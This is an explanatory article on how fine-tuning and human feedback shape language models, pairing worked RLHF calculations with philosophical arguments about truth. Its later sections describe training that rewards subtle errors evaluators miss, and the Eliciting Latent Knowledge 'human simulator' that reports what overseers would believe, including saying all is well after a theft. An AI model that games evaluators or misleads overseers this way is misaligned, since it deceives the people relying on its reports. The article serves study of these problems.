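# How fine-tuning and human feedback tie convincing answers to correct ones, and where the tie fails

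## How a text predictor is trained to carry out tasks

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. This further training is called fine-tuning or post-training. In one part of it, people write good responses and the model learns to imitate them. In another, people compare the model's own responses and pick the better ones, and the developers train the model to produce more like those. People can pick a false answer that sounds right over a true one, so whether the training makes a model more correct or only more convincing depends on what happens at each stage. The question "What is the capital of Poland?" can serve as an example throughout.

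### Pre-training

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the text itself supplies the token that really came next. The loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, depends on how probable the model had rated that token:

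loss = −[log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The loss is the sum, over every token in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token when predicting it from the ones before. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", with "Warsaw" as one token. If the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.3, that position adds 1.2 to the loss, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *RLHF Deciphered* that minimising this sum amounts to bringing the model's distribution over texts as close as possible to the distribution that the training texts came from.

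The formula has no term for truth. "Warsaw" gets a low loss because people usually write "Warsaw" there, and a false word also gets a low loss where people usually write it.

This stage produces a base model. Given the text "The capital of Poland is", it will probably continue with "Warsaw". Given the question "What is the capital of Poland?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Hungary?", because quiz questions on the web tend to come in lists. The base model has learned the fact, but it does not reliably give it when asked. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (2026), uses the same example with France.

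Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because pre-training captures the statistics of language while the user wants something done. The *intended task* is what the developers want the model to do, which here is to name the capital truthfully. Many intended tasks can't be trained on directly because nobody can write them down as a quantity to optimise. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a funny reply.

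### Demonstrations

The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with a response for the model to reproduce. One might pair the question about Poland with "The capital of Poland is Warsaw." SFT uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, but the data is different, as are some details that Lambert describes in the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. The loss excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions. Developers also change the parameters in smaller steps, typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pre-training, which helps preserve what the model learned there.

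Fine-tuning on demonstrations of many different tasks, each stated as an instruction, is called instruction tuning. It grew out of collections such as FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions, which put translation, classification, question answering and other tasks into one format so that a single model could train on all of them. Soon after the release of ChatGPT, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were the state of the art. More recent recipes use around a million examples, and other language models generate most of the responses.

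Imitation has limits that more data does not easily remove. Good demonstrations are hard to collect in quantity. As Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a model that imitates its demonstrator perfectly can at best become as good as the demonstrator. The loss is also a problem because it applies the same rule to every token. A response that names Kraków differs from the demonstration in a single word, and the loss treats that word like any other even though the whole answer depends on it.

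### Comparisons and the reward model

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as a main reason for moving from imitation to preferences. An evaluator reads a prompt with two responses and says which is better. For the question about Poland, the pair might be:

- A: "The capital of Poland is Warsaw."
- B: "The capital of Poland is Kraków, the historic seat of the Polish kings on the Vistula."

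An evaluator who knows some geography picks A. One who doesn't, and has no time to look it up, could easily pick B, which is just as confident and has more detail, most of it accurate. Here, *correctness* means success at the intended task, and *approval* means the evaluator's favourable judgement. A data set of comparisons records approval, and it reflects correctness only to the extent that evaluators recognise and prefer the correct answer.

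The next stage calls for a score on every response the model generates, far more than people could read. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a network that predicts how favourably evaluators would judge a response. Usually it is itself a pre-trained language model with a small extra network on top, which outputs one number. The link between these numbers and the evaluators' choices is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

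P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every reward changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. If evaluators pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons with B, a well-fitted model gives A a reward about one point higher than B's. The difference in reward therefore measures how consistently evaluators prefer one response to the other, regardless of which is true.

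Compressing people's judgements into one number assumes, as Chaudhari and colleagues note, that the user's goal can be expressed as a numerical score and that a neural network can approximate that score. The classical justification for a single score is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which holds for preferences that meet certain consistency conditions. In Lambert's view, given in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, human preferences in this setting meet essentially none of those conditions. They drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular, and have several dimensions. The last problem matters most here, because a single score mixes accuracy with tone, length and apparent effort, so a response can make up for a factual error by doing well on the others.

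In a common variant, a language model makes the comparisons in place of people. Anthropic's constitutional AI works this way, and a written list of principles guides the judging model.

### Reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the model trains on its own attempts. It generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored above a baseline and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. The updated model then generates a new batch. In GRPO, a popular algorithm, the baseline is the average score of the responses to the same prompt. If four attempts at the Polish question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the first and last attempts become more likely and the middle two less likely. If all four scored the same, the model would learn nothing from them. A model that fails every attempt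 in the same way therefore can't improve by this method, which is the reason Verma gives for training by imitation first.

Training a reward model on human comparisons and then using it for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made it standard to start with SFT, then train a reward model, then apply reinforcement learning.

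Developers do not let the algorithm chase the score without restraint. A reward model is an approximation, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and it can assign badly wrong scores to responses unlike those in the set. If training pushes too hard, the score keeps climbing while the real quality of the responses falls, a failure called overoptimisation. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

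average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the model in training, and π₀ for the model at the start of this stage, usually the model produced by SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over responses y that π generates, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the reward less influence.

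This objective has an exact solution, which Murphy derives:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best attainable model multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. The optimum therefore only redistributes probability among responses the starting model could already produce.

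### One procedure, two outcomes

A weak starting model might answer "Warsaw" 30% of the time and give the convincing wrong answer, "Kraków", the other 70%. If β is 0.5, a one-point advantage multiplies a response's weight by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4.

If the correct answer scores one point more, its weight becomes 0.3 × 7.4, or about 2.2, against 0.7 for the wrong answer, so its share of the total is 76%. If the wrong answer scores one point more, its weight becomes 0.7 × 7.4, or about 5.2, against 0.3 for the correct answer, whose share falls to about 5%.

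| Answer | Before training | Correct answer scores one point more | Wrong answer scores one point more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw (correct) | 30% | 76% | 5% |
| Kraków (wrong) | 70% | 24% | 95% |

The favourable case stops at 76% because of the penalty. The correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, so a model that always said "Warsaw" would have an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 0.40. At 76%, the average reward is 0.76 and the penalty is 0.22, for a total of 0.54. The unchanged starting model would get a total of 0.30.

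The two cases use the same model, prompt, formula and value of β. They differ only in which answer scores higher, and the scores came from the evaluators' choices. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point advantage for "Kraków" means that evaluators picked it in 73 of 100 comparisons. A much weaker preference for "Kraków" also does damage. The optimum multiplies the model's original odds between two answers by the evaluators' odds raised to the power 1/β, which is 2 when β = 0.5. Evaluators who pick "Kraków" 60 times in 100 favour it by odds of 1.5 to 1. Squaring those odds gives 2.25 to 1, which lowers the share of "Warsaw" from 30% to 16%. If they picked "Warsaw" 60 times in 100, its share would rise to 49%. These figures assume that the reward model fits the choices perfectly and that the algorithm reaches the optimum, neither of which holds exactly in practice.

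### Other sources of the score

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives the reward of a response in terms of the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to it: r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the Z terms, because the formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. The result is a loss on the language model itself, which falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the starting model and the rejected one loses it. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it learns only from preference data, so it depends on the evaluators in the same way.

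Automatic checks do remove that dependence, where they exist. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run software tests on code. The response gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before with this number in place of the reward model's score. Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024, when they used it for their model Tülu 3, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model in January 2025. Verma reports that projects with a usable check often skip preference tuning. Developers of general assistants tend to use both, as DeepSeek did in R1's final stage, where checks scored the reasoning problems and reward models scored the rest.

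A program that looks for the word "Warsaw" would give answer A its point no matter how well answer B reads. But as Verma warns, a check that can't be swayed by good writing may still measure the wrong thing. This program would also accept the wrong answer "The capital is Kraków, which took over from Warsaw." Summaries, jokes and personal advice have no answer key, so the score has to come from somebody's judgement of the response or from a model that imitates such judgements.

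## The argument that training rewards doing the task, and the objections to it

When there is no answer key, the score used in training comes from people's judgement, and people care about truth. An evaluator who notices that one of two answers names the wrong capital will normally pick the other because of that mistake. Several philosophers have therefore concluded that fine-tuning can change what counts as success for a language model. A base model succeeds by continuing text in a likely way, but once people have rewarded it for true answers, a false answer is a failure even if it sounds natural.

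Most of these philosophers were asking whether a system that has only handled text can represent anything outside text. Their answers depend on what training rewards, so they are also relevant to whether training makes a model correct or only convincing.

### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Demonstrations are correct, because the people who write them carry out the intended task.
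2. Evaluators prefer correct responses, and they prefer them because they are correct.
3. Training keeps the dispositions that earned rewards and weakens the others. (A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of prompt.)
4. What counts as success for a trained system depends on why training kept its dispositions.
5. So success for the fine-tuned model is correct performance of the task, not likely text.

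The argument depends heavily on the word "because" in the premise about evaluators. If evaluators simply liked long responses, and the long ones happened to be correct, training would select for length. Accuracy would rise for a while, but the gain would vanish as soon as the model produced long responses that were wrong.

The premise about demonstrations supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate, so a demonstrator who believes that Kraków is the capital of Poland trains the model to say so. At this stage, training favors true answers only through the developers' choice of people and texts. Comparisons look more promising because an evaluator can reject a response for being false.

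### If Poland moved its capital

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) defends the idea that training history settles what counts as success. He starts by noting that a model's behaviour fits more than one description. A model that answers "Warsaw" has named the capital of Poland, and it has also produced the most likely next token. As long as most people write the truth about Poland, the same answers count as successes under both descriptions.

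Williams separates the two with an invented case. Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but the news is briefly slow to spread, and most people still write "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" too. The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict text, because what people write has hardly changed.

To decide between the descriptions, Williams borrows a theory philosophers developed for animals, chiefly Nicholas Shea's 2018 version. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark flying things. The habit has survived because those things have usually been flies, which nourish the frog. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed, even if its target was small, dark and flying. In Shea's account, both natural selection and learning from feedback can determine what counts as success in this way.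 Language models learn from feedback, so Williams examines what that feedback depended on.

Pre-training adjusts a model to predict the next token in the text, whether or not the likeliest continuation is true. With human feedback, developers may ask evaluators how helpful, honest and harmless a response is, and a wrong response then tends to be rated lower because it is wrong. Williams concludes that models trained this way can acquire tasks that include giving true answers. By that standard, the fine-tuned model that still says "Warsaw" after the move has made a mistake, while the base model has not.

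This leaves open how the model arrives at its answers. A base model might contain an accurate internal map of countries and capitals, and depart from it when the text calls for a speaker who is bad at geography. Or it might contain only associations between words. To find out, Williams proposes adjusting the model's internal activity to fit either the real pairing of countries with capitals or the pairing most common in text, and seeing which adjustment helps more. The two pairings differ for countries such as Australia and Nigeria, since people may well mention Sydney and Lagos more often than the capitals.

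Help would mean more probable text for a base model and more true answers for a model trained on human feedback. Chen and colleagues did something close to the first half of this in 2023. They pushed a model's internal activity away from the true coordinates of a city, and the model became much worse at naming the city's country. But they used only base models and did not test the rival explanation based on word patterns.

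### Influence, function and reliability

Readers can easily conclude more than the argument supports, because it contains three claims that can be confused. The influence claim is that correctness affected the reward. The function claim is that correctness is therefore what counts as success for the model. The reliability claim is that the model is therefore usually correct.

The influence claim is weak, since it holds if being false lowers a response's expected reward by any amount. Length, confidence and politeness may influence the reward in the same sense, and perhaps more strongly. Arguing from influence to function therefore requires a reason to single out correctness among the things that evaluators responded to. If the model instead has several functions, as an animal's coat both warms it and hides it, then a response can succeed by one standard and fail by another, and the theory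 does not predict which standard training will favour when they conflict.

It is even harder to infer reliability from function, because a function sets a standard but doesn't determine how often the system meets it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the example of a system for detecting predators. If missing a predator could be fatal, a system that raises many false alarms may be better than one that misses a single real threat. Most of its alarms could be false even though their function is to detect predators.

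Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine a model whose parameters were set at random and happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same answers to every question. But on their view, the random model's internal states have no functions, because no training selected them. If two models can give the same answers and still differ in function, a user cannot work out how often a model's answers are right from its function alone.

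A model can also be reliable without having the function. For example, a base model correctly completes sentences about well-known capitals because people usually write the right name, whether or not its training ever rewarded truth.

### Judges who rank on truth alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their version of the argument on a distinction between proximate and ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token. An ultimate function is a broader goal that the model accomplishes by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They take this notion of function from biology. The function of hearts is to pump blood because hearts still exist as a result of past hearts pumping blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. Learning can give functions to a model's internal states in the same way that natural selection gave one to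 hearts.

Their main illustration uses DPO. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions. They collect pairs of responses and ask judges to rank each pair on truth alone, preferring the response with more truthful information and fewer falsehoods. DPO then makes the preferred responses more probable and the others less so. Training keeps internal states that carry information about the world because they help the model produce the responses that judges prefer. Those states then have the ultimate function of tracking the facts.

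One obvious objection is that language models invent things. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that even a partly inaccurate model can have states with this function. Anything that has a function can fail to perform it, and an answer is a mistake only if it was meant to meet some standard. If nothing in the model is supposed to track Poland's capital, "Kraków" is just an unlikely string of text. Evidence of invented facts therefore counts against the claim that models are reliable, but not against the claim that their states have this function. However, because the function claim is compatible with any number of wrong answers, it gives users no assurance that the next answer will be right.

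The example depends heavily on its judges. It assumes that they consider only truth, and it leaves out any mistakes they might make. Real evaluators weigh several qualities at once. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the other usual criteria also concern the world, since a response is helpful only if it really serves the user's goals. That is true of helpfulness, but an evaluator typically reads the response without seeing what happens to a user who relies on it, and so rewards responses that seem helpful.

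They also limit their conclusion to cases where developers make accuracy an explicit criterion, and to the subject areas where preference tuning stressed it. If evaluators checked claims about medicine but never claims about Polish history, a model could acquire the function only for medicine.

In the same paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that pre-training alone can sometimes select for states that track the world, which would narrow the gap between base models and fine-tuned ones. Their evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers changed a square in that record, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Tracking the board improved its predictions because the game's rules govern every move in the transcripts. Ordinary text doesn't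 always follow the facts in this way. Where people repeat a common error, a model that predicts their text well repeats it too, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training alone to select for such states only in limited domains.

### Truthfulness as an acquired goal

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, reach a similar conclusion by asking whether models have beliefs. They describe belief as a state that is judged by whether it is true. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant does nothing wrong by imagining that they are, but if they believe it, their belief is defective.

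Hofweber and colleagues argue that nothing inside a base model meets this description, even if the model contains a picture of the world. The picture is there to help predict the training data, and a simplified, false one would serve that purpose perfectly well if it predicted the data more efficiently. They say fine-tuning can change this, because people can reward a response for more than its fit with the data, including for being helpful, concise, elegant and truthful. When truthfulness is among the qualities rewarded, the model's internal states can acquire it as a new goal and so become beliefs.

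Elsewhere in the paper, Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between being irrational and being arational, which shows how much this argument establishes. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they have broken a rule that applies to people, while a toaster is arational because the rule doesn't apply to it. Fine-tuning for truthfulness would make a model the kind of thing such rules apply to. Its false outputs would then count as failures, but it might still produce many of them.

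Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning about base models also raises a difficulty for their conclusion. If a false picture of the world is good enough for pre-training when it helps to predict the data, then it is good enough for fine-tuning when it helps to earn the reward. The reward is a single number, so elegance can make up for a lack of truth. They can reply that truthfulness is part of the reward, so a false picture lowers it. How much it does so depends on how often evaluators recognise the falsehood.

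### Prediction after fine-tuning

Some critics deny that fine-tuning changes the model's task. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that when a user asks who first walked on the Moon, the model in effect answers a different question about which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions. The model does the same thing when it completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins, although the relevant fact is then about an imaginary world. Shanahan holds that this is still true after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because fine-tuning skews the distribution of text but the model still produces likely sequences from it. The mathematics of RLHF fits this description, since the optimum only reweights the starting model's distribution.

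In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the inference from a model's training objective to "all it does is predict tokens" the redescription fallacy. They object that it leaves out the later training that optimises models for other things, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A heart pumps blood by contracting, and a model might likewise answer questions correctly by producing tokens that are likely under a suitably altered distribution.

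Shanahan makes a further argument that this reply does not answer. A person who says that Burundi lies south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask someone or debate the question. The model by itself cannot check its words against anything outside its text. During fine-tuning the evaluator may look at the map, but the model receives only a reward. After training it receives no reward either, so if Poland moved its capital tomorrow, a fine-tuned model working from memory would be as wrong as a base model. Shanahan accepts that a larger system built around a model might meet a standard of truth if it could engage with the world in the right way.

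Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) take a position between these in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They propose a test for what pre-training selects: a base model's answers would have been different if human texts had been different and the world the same, but not if the world had been different and the texts the same. Post-training weakens this dependence on human texts when it rewards correct answers, so fine-tuned models are no longer pure mimics. But it can also reward humanlike answers, which strengthens the pressure towards mimicry, and Schwitzgebel and Pober think that patterns learned in pre-training still explain most of what the models do.

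They call something a mimic if it has a feature because that feature resembles one found elsewhere, which an observer takes as a sign of some hidden quality. A harmless snake that shakes its tail like a rattlesnake is protected because predators have learned to avoid venomous snakes. The polished answer about Kraków, "the historic seat of the Polish kings on the Vistula", can succeed in the same way. Such detail often signals that a writer knows the subject, and evaluators who rely on that signal will reward the detail whether or not the knowledge is there.

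Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) make a related charge in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word, in which a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the system's purpose is to produce convincing, humanlike text, and accuracy is at best a by-product.

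Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept part of this. They explicitly do not credit models with any conception of truth or falsity, so they need not claim that a model cares about truth. But they would dispute the account of the system's purpose, since evaluators who reject false answers give the training another aim besides sounding human. Neither side can settle that dispute from the design of the training alone. If evaluators catch nearly every falsehood, convincing them requires true answers, and the same outputs serve both purposes. If evaluators catch few, Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe the incentive better. Ruyant proposes in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed. This account covers both cases, because the makers determine how closely the class follows the facts.

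### The world, or what evaluators believe about it

Other critics accept that fine-tuning changes what counts as success and ask what the new standard is. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper, applies the same kind of theory as Williams but reaches a different conclusion. On its account, the internal states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, not the world itself. Fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs about the world, as people express them in texts and in their ratings of outputs, but the states still do not represent the world itself.

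Williams's example shows the force of the objection if we suppose that Poland's capital moved to Kraków before fine-tuning and the evaluators don't know. They reward "Warsaw" and reject "Kraków", so training strengthens an answer that has become false. If someone then told them about the move, they would reward "Kraków" instead, even though nothing else had changed in Poland, because the reward follows the facts only when the evaluators' beliefs do.

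The comparison with the frog also becomes weaker. A fly helps a frog survive whether or not anyone recognises it as food, but truth affects a reward only through somebody's judgement.

Defenders can answer that reward still depends on the facts even when people judge the answers. Evaluators mostly believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is, so the fact helps to explain the belief, and the belief explains the reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people rely on similar chains all the time. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others who had been in contact with it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that links to the world through other people's language are much like the links people often have to the things they discuss. The harder problem, it argues, is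 that the model also needs functions directed at particular things in the world, and representing those things has to help fulfil those functions.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, thinks that models fail here. The theory gained its credibility from animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas language models are selected for adequate language. In Cojocariu's view, this selection history is connected to the world only through human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) takes a similar view and warns that, because models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the training data and feedback, those people can easily distort those truths.

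The two sides disagree about whether a model can represent the world if it is connected to the world only through other people's minds. They can still agree about what happens in training. Rewarding agreement with evaluators' beliefs rewards true answers when those beliefs are true and false answers when they are false, whether or not truth is called the model's function.

### Reporting the truth and reporting what the evaluator would believe

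The philosophical objections leave open what a model will do on questions that evaluators could not have judged. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu took up that problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show, possibly using a detailed internal model of the room. A thief could take the diamond and fool the cameras so that the footage looks normal. The system's internal model might register the theft even though the people watching could not see it.

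The owners want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They therefore train a component, the reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal model. People supply the correct answers for scenes that they can judge with confidence, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. Two very different reporters could do well:

- A direct translator works out from the internal model whether the diamond is there, and says so.
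- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer and earn the same reward on every scene that people judge correctly. If people were fooled and mislabeled some of the training scenes, the human simulator earns more because it reproduces their errors. After training, their answers differ in exactly the cases where the owners most need the truth. When the thief has fooled the cameras, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well.

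The premise that training keeps the dispositions that earned rewards may be true without determining which disposition the model has, because telling the truth and telling evaluators what they would believe can earn identical rewards throughout training. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not help, because the reporter that tells the truth (the direct translator) and the one that tells evaluators what they would believe both get those right too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising complicated reporters or giving evaluators help from AI systems, and looked for a case in which each could fail.

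One could still argue from a theory of function that the human simulator's job was to report the truth, because truth explained the evaluators' labels. Its report on the missing diamond would then count as a malfunction, but the owners would still have lost the diamond. The problem shows that good rewards on questions people can judge do not determine how a model behaves on questions they can't. It does not show that trained models are human simulators. That depends on whether training can more easily find a simulator or a model that reports what it knows, and simulating a person's beliefs may itself be difficult.

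### How much evaluators have to notice

So the outcome depends heavily on how often evaluators notice errors. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how. An evaluator compares a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the evaluator notices the error, in which case the correct answer wins. An evaluator who misses the error picks the polished answer with probability q. The correct answer can therefore win in two ways:

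P(correct answer wins) = d + (1 − d)(1 − q)

If q is 0.8, evaluators who see no error choose the more polished answer four times out of five. At a detection rate d of 0.9, the correct answer wins 92% of comparisons. At 0.3 it wins only 44%, so training on those comparisons favours the wrong answer. The two answers win equally often when d = 1 − 1/(2q), which is 0.375 here.

The last column below shows the result of applying the RLHF optimum to the figures, with the same β of 0.5, 30% starting share of correct answers and idealised assumptions as in the earlier Warsaw and Kraków example.

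| Detection rate | Correct answer wins | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 66% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 21% |
| 0 | 20% | 3% |

At a detection rate of 0.3, the influence claim is still true. If the polished answer contained no error, it would beat the plain one 80% of the time. Its error lowers that to 56%, so evaluators do penalise it for being wrong. But it still wins more than half the time, and training cuts the share of correct answers from 30% to 21%.

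The threshold also depends on q, the chance that an evaluator who misses the error prefers the polished wrong answer. If q is 0.6, evaluators need to notice only just over one error in six for training to favour the correct answer. If q is 0.5, polish has no effect on evaluators who miss the error, so any detection is enough. Even if those evaluators always chose the polished answer, training would still favour the correct one if evaluators caught more than half of the errors. Developers can therefore make training more likely to favour correct answers by helping evaluators find errors or by making the competing responses more similar in style.

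Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice, and training acts on that difference. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, makes a crude error 40% of the time and a subtle one 20% of the time. Evaluators notice the crude error with probability 0.9 and the subtle one with probability 0.3, and both come in the same polished style, with q again at 0.8. If the rewards reflect how each error fares against the correct answer, and β is 0.5, the optimum looks like this:

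| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 40% | 55% |
| Crude error | 40% | under 1% |
| Subtle error | 20% | 45% |
| Answers with an error that evaluators would miss | 18% | 31% |

The model has become more accurate, but its answers are also more likely to mislead. Evaluators would have noticed 70% of its errors before training and would notice 31% afterwards, because nearly all the remaining errors are subtle. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement, and one who asked evaluators to look for mistakes would see an even larger one.

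The calculation leaves out some factors that favour correct answers and others that count against them. Real evaluators sometimes see errors that are not there and reject correct answers, which weakens the reward for being correct. But correct answers are often well written too, and when two answers are equally well written, even a low detection rate favours the correct one. The detection rate also varies with the evaluator's knowledge, time and available material. Experiments have measured how far it can fall when evaluators are short of time. An evaluator judging a summary may have the original text to check it against, while one judging an answer about an obscure historical date may have no source to consult.

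## Summaries: from copied sentences to summaries preferred over human ones

Evaluators can check a summary against the original text, which contains every fact the summary should report, so they should be at least as likely to notice errors here as in any other task. OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train models to summarise in 2019 and 2020. The 2019 model mostly copied sentences from the source. The 2020 model wrote its own summaries, and evaluators preferred them to the ones people had written.

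### A model that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI base model, to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and posts from Reddit. Evaluators working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each text with four summaries and picked the best. Their instructions were short: a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the text.

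The largest runs used 60,000 of these judgements. Evaluators worked during the reinforcement learning so that they always saw recent summaries, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model as judgements came in.

Evaluators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But Ziegler and colleagues found that the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Evaluators even preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's summary for 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the news articles.

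Copying has one great advantage, which is that a sentence lifted from a text usually stays true. The researchers checked summaries of 30 texts from each source themselves and counted those that made only statements the text supported:

| Training | Accurate on Reddit posts | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| None after pre-training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
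| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The model in the last row copied sentences. The models trained with SFT paraphrased more and often swapped names or merged sentences into something false.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that the evaluators followed their instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying. The base model sometimes copied sentences, and because these were accurate, the reward reinforced copying. On this account, the training worked, but the researchers had forgotten to ask for summaries in the model's own words.

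That does not explain why evaluators so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries by people. Ziegler and colleagues therefore suspected that some evaluators mainly looked for copying, because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. The researchers did not catch this in time, partly because judgements went straight into training.

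Other figures from the project are consistent with this suspicion. When two of the researchers judged the same four Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 61% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. A researcher and an evaluator agreed less often, either 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

An evaluator who looks for copied sentences rewards accuracy as long as accurate summaries are copied ones. But such an evaluator would also reject an accurate paraphrase, so the reward depends on copying, which is only a sign of accuracy.

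### Training the evaluators

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on the earlier study, tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and trained only on Reddit. People who write long posts there often add a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a sentence or two. From about three million posts, the researchers selected 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Roughly two-thirds of these posts were about relationships. The researchers used the posters' summaries as demonstrations for SFT, and later compared the trained models' summaries against them.

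The team also defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who reads only the summary. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing instructions for others, and they hired about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The contractors were paid by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to hurry.

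New evaluators went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked quickly enough and agreed with them often enough. From then on, between 10% and 20% of each evaluator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see whose judgments were diverging from the others'. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the evaluators who did worst. They now collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of model training, which left time to check them.

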